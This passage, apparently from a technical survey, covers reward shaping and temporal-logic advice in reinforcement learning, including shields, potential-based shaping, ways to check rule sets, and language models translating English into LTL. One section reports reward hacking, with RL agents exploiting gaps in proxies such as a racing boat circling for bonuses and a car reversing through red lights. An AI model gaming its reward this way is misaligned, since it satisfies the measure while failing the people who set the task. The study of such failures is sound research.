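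In the last version, the corridor also got dirty. The best strategy was to follow the human along the corridor and keep sweeping there when the human went into the room. The shaped robot received both ALWAYS visible(human) and ALWAYS corridor, and the program added their potentials. A shield can't enforce both rules, because no action satisfies both once the human leaves the corridor, so the shielded robot had to follow the human into the room. The shaped robot outperformed both alternatives.

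Part of that advantage came from the extra rule. An earlier version of the work, *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (2020), compares the two methods more fairly because it gave the shaped robot only the rule about the human, the same imperfect rule the shielded robot had. It also used an older learning algorithm, R-learning. The shaped robot still beat the robot without advice, but only at first, and the shielded robot again failed to find the best policy.

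### The cart and the wall

Jiang and colleagues also tested the method without a full model, on a cart that balances a pole. The agent earned 1 point per step when the cart was within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of upright. In the usual version, the episode ends when either condition fails. In this test it continued, so the agent had to swing a fallen pole back up and could drive the cart away from the centre and never return.

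The rule was to keep the cart within range. To approximate W, the program predicted the cart's next position as

x + velocity × length of a time step.

If the prediction was out of range, the shield blocked the action in that direction, and the potential fell as the distance outside the range grew. The researchers tried multiplying this distance by 1, 10 and 100, and 100 helped most.

Without advice, the agent failed in most trials, because it almost never received a reward once the cart had left the range. Both shaping and shielding improved learning greatly. When the researchers gave the range as 2 instead of 2.4, the shielded agent earned less on average than the shaped one. This mistake was mild, since a cart that balances its pole within 2 units of the centre still earns full reward. It left the shielded agent less room to manoeuvre but did not direct it anywhere harmful.

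In the last experiment, an agent moved around a 6-by-6 grid with a reward of 100 in one square. The agent jumped to a random square when it reached the reward, or after 100 steps without reaching it. The advice was to move only down or right, with a potential of 1 for these moves and −1 for the others. With no wall, the shielded agent did best. The researchers then added a wall that blocked the way down from some squares. A shielded agent directly above the wall could not reach the reward by moving only down and right, so it had to wait for the next random jump. The shaped agent learned to go around the wall and still did better than the agent without advice. It performed about as well as an agent with a hand-made potential based on distance, the kind that Ng and colleagues had used.

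The agent could easily overrule this advice because the potentials were small. The shortest route to the reward takes about five steps on average, so a good policy earns roughly 20 points per step and loses about that much for each wasted step. The advice separates a recommended move from the others by only 2 points. In the cart-pole task, the designer had scaled up the penalty for leaving the range, so a seriously wrong range might have taken much longer to unlearn.

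### Stating how sure the adviser is

The cleaning robot's owner cannot specify that the rule only usually holds. In *A Framework for Flexibly Guiding Learning Agents*, Elbarbari and colleagues (2022) generate shaping rewards from LTLf formulas and let the user express uncertainty about the advice. They tested the method with one agent and with several, using advice of differing accuracy, and it performed at least as well as their baseline. In their earlier paper, *LTLf-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they reported faster learning and better final policies in a flag-collecting task, even though the formulas contained very little knowledge. LTLf formulas describe finite traces, so they suit tasks that end, whereas Jiang and colleagues' rules suit tasks that go on forever.

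*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) handles uncertainty without temporal logic. An expert might advise that a square with a hole is "likely not beneficial", and the program adjusts the probability of stepping there from the neighbouring squares. The method suits experts who must advise on matters just outside their field. But it relies on experts judging their own confidence well, and even people trained in formal methods failed to do this in Siu and colleagues' capture-the-flag test.

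### A guarantee that failed

Writing advice as an ordinary reward, such as 50 points whenever the agent picks up the key, is easier than designing a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), which was meant to make any such reward safe. The program reverses the sign of the advice and learns its long-run value Φ(s, a) while the agent trains. It then uses this changing value as the potential:

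F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

with the newest estimate for the first term and the previous one for the second. They claimed that if Φ starts at 0, the advice can't change the best policy.

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found a mistake in the proof. Shaping lowers the value of each action by its current potential, but the proof used the potential at the start of training. Starting the potential at 0 therefore removes the bias only for the first step.

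The consequence is easy to see once Φ has settled. On average, it then satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′),

and substituting this into the formula for F leaves F = advice. The agent is simply receiving the advice as extra reward. With 50 points per key, the best policy is once more to keep dropping the key and picking it up again.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the failure in a grid of four squares. The agent received 1 point for reaching the goal, while the advice gave 1 point for moves away from it. Over 50 runs, the agent with DPBA did not converge to the best policy, and more random exploration at the start did not help.

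They then corrected the method by adding the current potential back before the agent compares actions. Bad advice no longer changed the final policy, but good advice now slowed learning. Because of the reversed sign, the potential of a recommended action becomes more and more negative during training. The agent adds back the latest potential, which is lower than the one the program used when it gave the shaping reward, so the correction penalizes the recommended action. Jiang and colleagues' agent doesn't have this problem, because its potential stays fixed.

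### Phasing the advice out

The replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q(s, a) from the task's reward and, separately, a value A(s, a) for the points in the advice. When it isn't exploring at random, it picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a),

where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. With C = 50, the advice has half its original weight after 25 episodes and none after 50. From then on, the agent acts on the task's reward alone. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes PIES as shrinking the shaping rewards, but only the influence of the advice on the agent's choices shrinks.

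In the four-square grid, PIES found the best policy despite the bad advice and learned slightly faster with good advice. The benefit was clearer in a 20-by-20 grid, where the advice favoured moving right or down, and in pole balancing, where it favoured pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning.

However, Behboudian and colleagues chose C to suit the advice. In the small grid, the best setting was 50 for good advice and 5 for bad. A designer who already knew whether the advice was good or bad would hardly need the method.

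Satsangi and Behboudian (2023), in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent judge the advice by its results. In the simplest version, the agent tosses a coin before each episode to decide whether to follow the advice or its own estimates. It permanently drops the advice once the average return from following it falls below the average from following its own estimates. Standard methods for choosing between two options can fail here because mediocre advice brings good returns from the start, while the agent's own policy needs time to improve. The coin toss allows that time, but an unlucky run can make the agent discard good advice. In four test settings, including the Atari game *Pong*, their methods learned faster with good advice and did not get stuck with bad advice.

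### How much bad advice can cost

A guarantee about the final policy doesn't limit how long the agent takes to find it. For average reward, *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that, under mild conditions, a potential over states can at most halve or double one measure of difficulty, the maximum expected hitting cost. This is roughly the reward an agent has to give up to get from one state to another, for the worst pair of states. If a potential reduces the reward given up on the outward trip, it increases the reward given up on the return trip by the same amount. The round-trip total doesn't change, so one direction must still account for at least half of it.

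The bound applies to a worst-case measure, and actual learning times can change far more. In the cart-pole task, the agents with advice learned, but the agent without it mostly failed. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the opposite effect in the Atari game *Kangaroo*, where an agent learned to play almost perfectly on its own but did much worse when given the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up". But in a block-stacking task, an agent that asked for advice only when it was unsure of its next action earned more reward than one that learned without advice.

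Even an accurate potential can mislead an agent early in training. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyses an agent that has to cross a grid with lava. The potential rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, in proportion to straight-line distance, and is also 0 whenever an episode ends, including in lava. Halfway to the goal, the best step forward earns at most 0.12 points of shaping reward, while stepping into lava earns 0.5. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal bring the same discounted shaping total, so shaping does not change the best policy. But until the agent finds the goal, its largest shaping rewards come from dying.

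Nobody has shown how well shaping from temporal-logic rules works when the advice is written to mislead. Jiang and colleagues leave this to future work, along with rules that depend on the past and environments whose possible transitions are unknown. All their false rules were still mostly helpful, because the kitchen did need cleaning and the reward did lie down and to the right. The closest evidence comes from the agent that Toro Icarte and colleagues advised to step on every nail and from Behboudian and colleagues' four-square grid. Both agents recovered, but in places small enough to explore completely. In a large building where only a distant kitchen gets dirty, a hostile rule such as ALWAYS corridor would lower the potential with every square the robot moved away from the corridor towards the kitchen. The robot would still recover the best policy under Jiang and colleagues' theorem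 if its estimates converged, but they can't converge until it has explored the kitchen.

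## Finding and repairing what the rules leave out

An agent can unlearn a bad rule only by experiencing its consequences, so it is better for the designer to find the mistake first. Most faulty rule sets come from well-meaning designers who left something out. Rules for the key-and-door grid can be incomplete in four ways.

| Gap | Example | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing proposition | The labelling function does not report holes | Falling into a hole leaves the same trace as stepping onto bare floor | Add a proposition and the code that computes it |
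| Missing rule | at(hole) exists, but no formula uses it | The fall appears in the trace, but no automaton reacts | Add a formula |
| Missing exception | "Never step on nails", on a map where nails fill the only doorway to the key | The rule rejects every route to the key | Narrow the formula |
| False rule | "Stay out of the second room until you have the key", when the key is in the second room | The rule rejects every route to the key | Remove the formula |

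A missing proposition or rule makes the formulas accept behaviour that the designer would reject, while a missing exception or a false rule makes them reject behaviour that the designer would accept. The last two examples have the same effect on these maps, but the nail rule is good advice on most other maps, so the designer should keep it in a narrower form. Misreading a formula can create similar gaps even if the designer had the right rule in mind.

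### Why the list of exceptions does not end

The designer can repair the nail rule by letting the agent cross a nail that blocks the only way forward. The agent should also cross a nail if the detour takes more than eight extra steps or if time is about to run out. Each of these exceptions is correct, but the next map may need another exception.

McCarthy, who had proposed the advice taker, later called this the qualification problem. One of his examples was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and anyone can keep adding such conditions. People don't list them because they assume everything is normal until they notice otherwise.

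A designer can imitate this with a single proposition, as in ALWAYS (if at(nail), then unusual). The formula stays short, but the labelling function now has to determine which situations are unusual, so the list still exists where readers of the formula can't see it.

Some exceptions don't enlarge the automaton. ALWAYS (if at(nail), then blocked) still compiles to two states, although the designer needs to know the map to program the proposition "blocked". An exception that depends on the past adds states. If the grid contained boots that made nails harmless, the rule would be (NOT at(nail)) WEAK UNTIL at(boots), with one state for "no boots yet", one for "boots" and a dead end. With ten hazards that each require a different item, a single automaton needs 2¹⁰ + 1 = 1,025 states to record which items the agent has collected. Splitting the rule into ten small automata saves states, but the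 agent still has to handle every combination of items.

Exceptions also make formulas harder to read. Chechik, Kang and colleagues, in *Specification Engineering*, a report on a seminar held in September 2025, describe an experiment by Shahar Maoz and Ilia Shevrin with 181 participants and 59 formulas. Removing negations and reducing the number of operators were among the changes that helped readers most. The formulas had no temporal operators, which would presumably make reading harder still. A designer who keeps adding exceptions to a ban may end up with

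ALWAYS NOT (at(nail) AND NOT blocked AND NOT has(boots)),

which has three negations. The formula ALWAYS (if at(nail), then (blocked OR has(boots))) has the same meaning and no negations. Maoz and Shevrin wrote a program that rewrites formulas to make them easier to read, and a second experiment with 57 people gave strong evidence that it helps.

### How much work the rules take

In *Specification*, Rozier (2016) calls writing specifications arguably the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems. In one study of an automated air-traffic control system, people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs for a checking program that ran for less than ten hours. A larger follow-up took over 1,000 hours of preparation for 1,620 checks of about five minutes each, or 135 hours of computing. The inputs included a model of the system as well as the formulas, so these figures overstate the time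 needed to write the rules alone. A designer who only shapes rewards often doesn't need such a model, but still has to program the labelling function.

Nine years later, according to Chechik and colleagues, researchers at the seminar still had no shared definition of a good specification. They also found that engineers receive little training in validation, or checking that formulas match the real world and what people want. Validation can be much of the work. One participant, Pamela Zave, reported that 62% of the code in a formal model of network architecture was there only for validation.

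### Whether advice has to be complete

Rules that serve only as advice don't have to be complete if a separate reward defines the task properly. On the grid, the points for the door, the nails and each step already determine the best policy, so potentials built from incomplete rules leave it unchanged.

Overcoming gaps in the rules can still take more training time than the designer has, as it did for the agents that fell into holes while following advice about keys and doors. Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2013), in *Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping*, found a similar problem in a maze where an agent earned 100 points at the exit for every flag it had collected. They built the potentials from a plan that left out some of the flags. The reward was correct, but the agent performed below its best throughout 50,000 episodes.

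The reply also assumes that someone has written a correct reward. People often turn to formulas because they find that difficult.

### When the rule is the goal

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to use a formula in place of a reward. The agent looks for the policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula, and nothing else counts. For a warehouse robot that has to carry boxes without hitting obstacles, they propose

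EVENTUALLY g AND ALWAYS NOT o,

where g stands for the target location and o for obstacles. They consider this more intuitive and precise than a reward function. But if g is true whenever the robot is at the target, a robot that leaves the box behind satisfies the formula. This gap would do little harm if the robot also earned a reward for each delivered box. If the formula is the whole goal, the robot has no reason to pick up a box at all.

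The harm from a gap depends on the value of what is missing. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) compare a true reward with a proxy, the reward the agent receives. They call the two hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is harmless, because a robot that scores higher on the other two rooms never does worse overall. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything left out is worth no more in total than any single thing included.

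By this standard, "key, then door" looks like a safe goal for the grid. The formula leaves out the nails, but each nail deducts only 9 points more than an ordinary step, so it takes 112 nails to outweigh the 1,000 points at the door.

The formula is less reliable when policies succeed with different probabilities. Suppose policy A always reaches the door in 40 steps, 20 of them on nails, for a return of 781. Policy B takes a 40-step route without nails, but one time in ten it gets lost and runs out of time after 100 steps. Its average return is 0.9 × 961 − 0.1 × 100 ≈ 855. The formula ranks A higher because A succeeds 100% of the time instead of 90%, but B earns more of the original reward on average.

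Skalse and colleagues prove that such reversals are almost unavoidable. If the agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. In the product, satisfying a formula is an ordinary reward, so the result also applies to formulas.

For a finite set of policies, there is always a harmless proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward, as long as the policies don't all lie on one line when plotted by how often each takes each action in each state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition, which the original theorem lacked. Even when the condition holds, the designer's formula may not be one of the harmless proxies.

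A hackable pair of rewards shows only that hacking is possible, since the agent may never learn the policies that the two rewards rank differently. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a milder standard, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy counts as hackable only if optimizing it leads to less true reward than the base policy achieves. If the base policy returns 700, policy A would count as an improvement, although B is better still.

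Most documented cases of gaming involve ordinary rewards or scores. Skalse and colleagues cite a well-known case in which a boat in a racing game circled to collect bonus items and ignored the track. The closest case with a formal rule is Li and colleagues' simulated car, which reversed through red lights without its reward machine recording a violation. The rule against running red lights was what the designers wanted, but the labels had a gap.

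*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that researchers typically respond to such a failure by revising the proxy, reconsidering the task or adding constraints that rule out the exploit. When the rules are written in temporal logic, each new constraint is another formula that may have gaps of its own.

### Checks before training

Rules are cheapest to correct early. Rozier cites aerospace estimates that early design phases introduce 70% of faults but reveal only 3.5%. Removing a fault at acceptance or in operation costs 300 to 1,000 times as much as removing it early.

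A designer can begin by describing some episodes, deciding which are good, and running their traces through the automata. Here is what happens with the key-then-door rule and the nail rule:

| Episode | Designer's verdict | Rules' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Key, then door, on bare floor | Good | Accept |
| The agent never moves | Bad | Reject |
| Key, then door, after 400 steps of wandering | Bad | Accept |
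| Key, then door, across nails that fill the only doorway | Good | Reject |

The third row shows a missing rule, and the fourth shows a missing exception. If the designer wants different verdicts for two episodes with the same trace, a proposition is missing.

The next step, which Rozier recommends, is to test whether each formula has a trace that satisfies it and a trace that violates it, and whether a single trace can satisfy all the formulas. No agent can follow a formula that no trace satisfies, and a formula that no trace violates has no effect. Free software can run these tests.

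Rules can pass all three checks and still be impossible to follow in a given environment. "Get the key" and "never step on nails" are compatible as formulas, but an agent can't follow both on the map where nails fill the doorway. A realizability check is stricter because it requires a strategy that satisfies the rules whatever the environment does. If the designer includes the building's layout, this check would show that the cleaning robot can't always stay in the corridor and keep the human in view. For LTL, the check takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

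The designer should also look for conditions that never arise. A rule about a low battery has no effect in a simulator where the battery never runs down. Vacuity checks detect some of these conditions from the formulas alone, but detecting others requires a model of the system.

A last check is for coverage, which researchers define in several ways. For the grid, a simple version is to list every event that earns or loses points and confirm that each appears in at least one formula. The agent loses 1,000 points for a hole, so this check would reveal if no formula included holes.

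These checks are easier if the designer adds one rule at a time. Chechik and colleagues describe a case study by Maoz and Jan Oliver Ringert in which participants wrote temporal-logic specifications either step by step or in separate modules. The step-by-step specifications were easier to validate, while the modular ones were faster to debug and had fewer conflicts that made a specification impossible to implement.

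### Checks during training

Test traces cover only situations the designer thought of. Training produces thousands of others, and the automata already sort them into stages. The program can count how many steps the agent spends in each automaton state and record which state each episode ends in.

| What the counts show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The key-then-door machine hardly ever leaves its first state | The key is too far away, its label never becomes true, or another rule keeps the agent from it |
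| Many episodes end early, in a state that is neither accepting nor a dead end | The environment ends them for a reason that the rules leave out, such as holes |
| The nail machine reaches its dead end in almost every episode, even late in training | The agent cannot avoid the nails, or the classifier reports nails on bare floor |
| The agent never enters some state | A condition never arises, or its label is broken |
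| The agent spends more and more time in a halfway state | That state pays too well |

Several rows have more than one possible cause. The designer can tell the causes apart by steering the agent by hand. If the machine changes state when the agent stands on the key's square, the label works and the problem is reaching that square.

### Checks after training

The most informative comparison is between how often the trained agent satisfies the rules and how much of the original reward it earns.

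| Rules satisfied | Original return | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Often | High | The rules have no serious gap in this environment |
| Often | Low | A rule or proposition is missing, and the agent obeys the rules while doing something costly |
| Rarely | High | A rule is false or lacks an exception, and the agent has learned to overrule it |
| Rarely | Low | The agent has not learned the task, and the state counts show where it gets stuck |

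The designer should make this comparison throughout training and save earlier policies. Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. If the rule itself is the goal, there is no original return to compare, so people have to watch and judge a sample of successful episodes.

To find out what each rule contributes, the designer can remove the rules one at a time and retrain. If learning slows or the return falls without a rule, the rule was useful. If the return rises, the rule was probably false or too broad. If nothing changes, the rule may be unnecessary, or it may overlap with another. When two rules keep the agent off the same nails, removing either one alone has no effect, so the designer should try removing both together before deleting either. With ten rules and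 ten runs per setting, the one-at-a-time test takes 110 runs, of which 100 have one rule removed and 10 use the full set.

Finally, the designer can add a rule known to be false. The rule should be plausible, such as one that names the wrong room for the key, because the agent may overcome an absurd rule too easily. If the agent reaches its usual return after a delay, the method can recover from such errors, and the delay indicates how much an unnoticed mistake would slow training. If the return stays low even with much longer training, the method is probably enforcing the rule. If the false rule makes no difference, the agent may be getting too little guidance from any of the rules.

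### Advice as a guess about the reward

Removing faulty rules by hand takes many training runs. *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment* (Neider, Gaglione and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that removes them while the agent learns. The agent's rewards depend on the past, and it is not given the reward machine that produces them. Each piece of advice is a DFA that is supposed to accept every sequence that earns a positive reward.

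1. The program builds a reward machine compatible with all the advice.
2. The agent learns with QRM as if this machine were correct.
3. If the rewards in an episode differ from the machine's predictions, the program stores the episode. If the agent earned a positive reward that some piece of advice ruled out, the program discards that advice.
4. The program builds the smallest machine that fits the stored episodes and the remaining advice, and the agent continues with it.

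The program finds the smallest machine by using a logic solver to test whether one state is enough, then two, and so on. The search is shorter when good advice has already ruled out most candidates.

In the main test, an agent in an office had to visit locations b, d, b, and g in that order. The table gives medians over 30 runs, except for the last column, which gives averages.

| Advice | Training steps to the best policy | Seconds spent building machines | Machines built |
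|---|---|---|---|
| None | 454,500 | 149.0 | 6.1 |
| Visit b | 307,500 | 13.9 | 5.0 |
| Visit b, then d | 189,000 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Visit b, then d, then b | 144,000 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| The whole sequence | 142,500 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Complete advice cut training to 31% of the steps, and advice that covered half the sequence cut it to 42%. Including the final location in the advice helped very little, probably because the agent learns about it from the reward. Advice about the final location alone also shortened training, but it increased the time spent building machines.

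Neider and colleagues report that the program quickly discarded incorrect advice and still found the best policy, but they give no figures. The program discards a whole piece of advice after one counterexample. On the grid, it would delete the claim "only episodes without nails earn the reward" after a single rewarded episode that crossed a nail, even if adding one exception would have made the claim correct. No episode contradicts advice that is too broad, so the program keeps it although it rules out very little.

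The agent is guaranteed to find the best policy only if episodes are long. For a grid with 1,250 states, and a reward machine and advice with three states each, the general bound is 30,000 steps per episode.

A second test revealed a gap that the program could not repair. A taxi had to carry a passenger from A to B, but its state did not record whether the passenger was on board. Without advice, the program built a machine with a single transition, for being at B with the passenger. The program repairs a machine only after a wrong prediction, and this one predicted every reward correctly, so the program never changed it and the agent never reached the best policy. The agent succeeded with the advice "be at A with no passenger waiting there", because this happens once the taxi has picked the passenger up. It also succeeded with advice that described the complete trip, but failed with the other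 three.

### Revising a faulty plan

Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko repair the facts used to build a plan. In their flag maze, a planning program takes a list of rooms, connections and flags and produces a sequence of steps. The potential is the number of the current step multiplied by a constant, so the plan works like a longer version of the key-then-door automaton. If the list includes a flag that does not exist, the agent can never complete the step for that flag and gets no guidance for the rest of the plan.

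In *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016) give each flag a confidence score. The score is the number of episodes in which the agent found the flag divided by the number in which it didn't. When the score falls below 0.3, the agent searches the flag's room by trying every action on every square. If it finds nothing, the program deletes the flag from the list and computes a new plan.

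They tested this with one, two and three non-existent flags, with ten runs of 50,000 episodes for each. Without revision, the agent did worse throughout the experiment than one with a correct plan, but with revision it caught up after a few hundred episodes. Tests with up to eight non-existent flags gave similar results. Part of the delay was deliberate, because the program waited a few hundred episodes before searching.

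The 2013 version also handled flags missing from the plan. When the agent picked one up, the program added it and replanned, and the agent again caught up within a few hundred episodes.

The search works only in simulation, because the agent has to jump back to squares with untried actions. It also assumes that nothing else changes the maze. In the experiments, every action had a fixed effect, so one try per action was enough.

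In *Knowledge Revision for Reinforcement Learning with Abstract MDPs*, Efthymiadis and Kudenko (2015) avoid the search. They describe the maze as a small MDP of rooms and flags and use its state values as potentials. After each episode, the program updates the probability p of every transition in this model. It adds α(1 − p) if the agent made the transition and subtracts αp otherwise. If the agent makes a transition that the model lacks, the program adds it with probability 1.

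With α = 0.1, the probability p of a non-existent doorway falls from 1 to about 0.35 after ten episodes and 0.12 after twenty. The probability of a real doorway that the agent has no reason to use falls just as fast, but rises again when the agent goes through it.

The researchers ran each test 30 times. Two to six non-existent flags did no harm even without revision, because every room still had a potential that led towards the exit. One to three missing flags slowed the agent down, and revision largely fixed this. Non-existent flags had done serious harm when the agent followed a single plan, so which kind of error matters more depends on how the program uses the facts.

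They also simulated a small drone that searched four buildings for a villain and could be caught on the way. The drone's map contained between two and five errors of each kind. With revision, the drone soon did about as well as one with a correct map. Without revision, it took around 1,000 episodes to find the best policy in three of the buildings, and in the fourth it began to improve only after more than 4,000. A drone with no map had not found a good policy in any building after 3,000 episodes, so an unrevised map was better than no map in three of the four.

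None of these programs can add a missing proposition. The maze agent could discover an unlisted flag only because its state already recorded which flags it had collected. But a missing proposition can leave a clue in the rewards. Suppose one step onto what the labels show as bare floor loses the agent 1 point and another loses it 1,000. If the two episodes have identical traces, no reward machine that reads only the trace can fit both. Either the reward is partly random or the vocabulary lacks something. A program can pick out the two episodes, but a person has to examine them to notice what is missing.

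## Getting rules from demonstrations and language models

The repair programs in the previous section all start with advice or facts that a person wrote. Other programs generate the first version themselves, from recorded episodes or an English description of the task. This saves the designer some writing, but the two sources lead to different kinds of mistakes.

### Rules from good and bad episodes

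*Learning Symbolic Temporal Advice for Guiding Reinforcement Learning* (Skaisgiris, Veronese and Meli, 2026) uses inductive logic programming, which searches for the shortest set of logical rules that fits a set of examples. The examples here are traces, and a formula should be true of those with a high return and false of those with a low return. The designer supplies the propositions and the form that formulas may take, and a program called ILASP searches for the shortest formula that fits.

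They tested the method on RockSample, in which a rover moves around a grid of rocks. Sampling a valuable rock earns 20 points, sampling a worthless one loses 20, and leaving the grid earns 10. The rover can check a rock's quality from anywhere, but the result is noisy and its accuracy depends on the distance. The demonstrations came from a handcrafted policy that never checks a rock from a distance.

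The program learned one rule for each kind of action. The last column shows what five of the six rules require when read literally as LTLf.

| Action | Learned rule | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Check | Never check a rock from a distance | No distant checks |
| Down | If a distant check ever comes, always move down | No distant checks |
| Left | It is never the case that the rover moves left until it makes a distant check | The first distant check does not come at the start or after nothing but left moves |
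| Up, right | Move up (or right) until the rover is not making a distant check | The first step is not a distant check |

The rule for "down" fits the demonstrations perfectly, though it looks absurd. The rover takes one action per step, so an episode with a distant check cannot consist only of downward moves. The rule's only effect is therefore to ban distant checks. The rule for sampling has a similar condition. If a distant check will come later, the rover must now sample any rock that is more than 50% likely to be valuable. An expert who never makes distant checks satisfies that rule whatever it samples.

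Every rule classified all the held-out traces correctly, and only the sampling rule had counterexamples in training (18). High accuracy shows that a rule separates good episodes from bad ones, but not that it does so for a sensible reason.

The program compiles each rule into an automaton. For every action the agent could take, it finds the number of transitions D that the automaton would still need to reach acceptance. The automaton then adds ρgᴰ to the action's weight w, where ρ is the rule's accuracy on held-out traces and g is a discount factor. If the action would make acceptance impossible, the automaton adds only 1 − ρ.

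When the agent explores, it favours actions with higher weights. Otherwise, it multiplies each positive value estimate by 1 + εw and divides each negative one by the same number before comparing them, where w is the action's weight and ε is the exploration rate. With w = 1, an estimate of 10 counts as 15 when ε is 0.5 and as 10.5 when ε is 0.05. The advice fades as ε falls during training, much as in policy invariant explicit shaping, and the rewards stay the same.

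Skaisgiris and colleagues ran Q-learning on grids of size 5, 10 and 15, with five maps and eight random seeds for each. Agents with the temporal advice learned faster than plain Q-learning and ended with better policies on all three sizes, although the rules came from small maps. The gap was widest on the larger maps, where plain Q-learning did not reach the best policy. Non-temporal rules and advice about macro-actions, which bundle several actions into one, both did worse than no advice, although they had helped planning programs in earlier work.

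Two of the six rules amount to the same simple ban. The experiment did not include an agent with only that ban, so it is unclear what the other rules added or whether the temporal operators explain this result.

The demonstrations also limit which rules can be learned. A rover that could judge a rock well from two squares away might save steps by doing so, but the expert never tried it, so the learned rules discourage it. In this experiment, someone had also already programmed a good policy, which is more work than writing the rule "never check from a distance" by hand.

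### Asking about the cases that matter

Recorded episodes do not show which of the expert's habits matter, but a program can get this information by querying a person. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that lists every LTLf formula up to a certain size that is consistent with the person's judgments so far. It picks two of these formulas and constructs a trace that satisfies only one of them. The person then judges whether the trace is acceptable, which eliminates one of the two formulas and every other formula that misclassifies the trace.

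In their example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up the next:

ALWAYS (if pickup, then NEXT ((NOT pickup) UNTIL deliver)).

Another candidate formula requires only that a delivery follow every pickup at some later step. It accepts the trace "pickup; pickup; deliver", which the correct formula does not, so rejecting that trace eliminates it. The program needed 16 answers to find the correct formula, or 20 without the hint that the robot should deliver an object after picking it up.

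The program found all 36 target formulas when it compared every remaining candidate, of which there were up to 5.1 million. After an initial sample of ten traces, it needed fewer than seven questions on average. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. With the rover, a question from a program like this could cover the case missing from the demonstrations, a successful episode that includes a distant check.

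The teacher in these experiments was another program that always answered correctly. A person who mislabelled one trace would eliminate the correct formula. But judging a single trace is easier than judging everything a rule allows, which most participants in the capture-the-flag study could not do reliably.

### Causes inferred during training

Facts about cause and effect can come from the agent's own episodes. Partovi Aria and Xu (2026), in *Inferring Causal Graph Temporal Logic Formulas to Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, start with a template such as "if these conditions hold, the effect follows between steps a and b", and leave its thresholds and time limits open. Their program stores each episode in which the effect does not occur, changes one variable at a time by a small amount, and simulates what would have happened. It gives each candidate cause three scores, based on whether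 forcing the cause produces the effect, whether preventing the cause prevents the effect, and how often the cause occurs. An optimisation method then picks the next thresholds and times to try, while the agent keeps learning from robustness rewards.

One test used a simulated gene network. To cure a cell with a certain pattern of mutations, the agent had to change gene 1 within steps 0 to 3, gene 2 within steps 3 to 6 and gene 4 within steps 6 to 9, and the cell needed a supportive neighbour. The other test used a power grid and the rule that generation should rise within five steps if the voltage at some point is below 0.90 and no neighbouring point reaches 0.90. In both tests, the agent learned faster than with plain Q-learning.

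The power-grid formula is labelled as a cause and its effect, but the agent controls the generators. Like the statement about crossing the road in the pedestrian test, the formula describes what a sensible agent does rather than how the environment works. The method also tunes only the numbers, so a person still has to know which genes matter and in what order. The program also needs a simulator that can restart from altered states.

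All the methods so far also need someone to supply the propositions. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) addresses the harder case where both the reward machine and the labelling function are unknown.

### From a sentence to a formula

If the designer can describe the task in English, a language model can translate it into temporal logic. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, tested two large models and a small translator of their own in November 2026. They counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the intended formula.

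| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 678 instructions for a robot that visits places and moves objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| 1,992 sentences with more deeply nested formulas | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| 599 commands for a rover in a mine | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The small translator runs on a cheap single-board computer and never writes free text. For simple commands, it answers fixed questions, such as whether there is a place the robot must never enter and which place that is. A program then assembles the formula from the answers. For nested formulas, the translator works inwards from the outermost operator, choosing all the symbols at each level in one step. Its formulas are always well-formed, but the middle row shows that a third of them can still have the wrong meaning.

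Language models translate English into temporal logic less accurately as the formulas get longer. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, found this on a benchmark of 1,475 formulas, where the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, got 69% right. Some of the errors were in the English paraphrases of the formulas. The researchers reviewed the paraphrases that every model had mistranslated and rewrote them where necessary, changing 29% of all the paraphrases. This raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points. Part of the gain was inevitable because they reviewed only the failures, but it suggests that many of the original paraphrases had not clearly expressed the intended formula.

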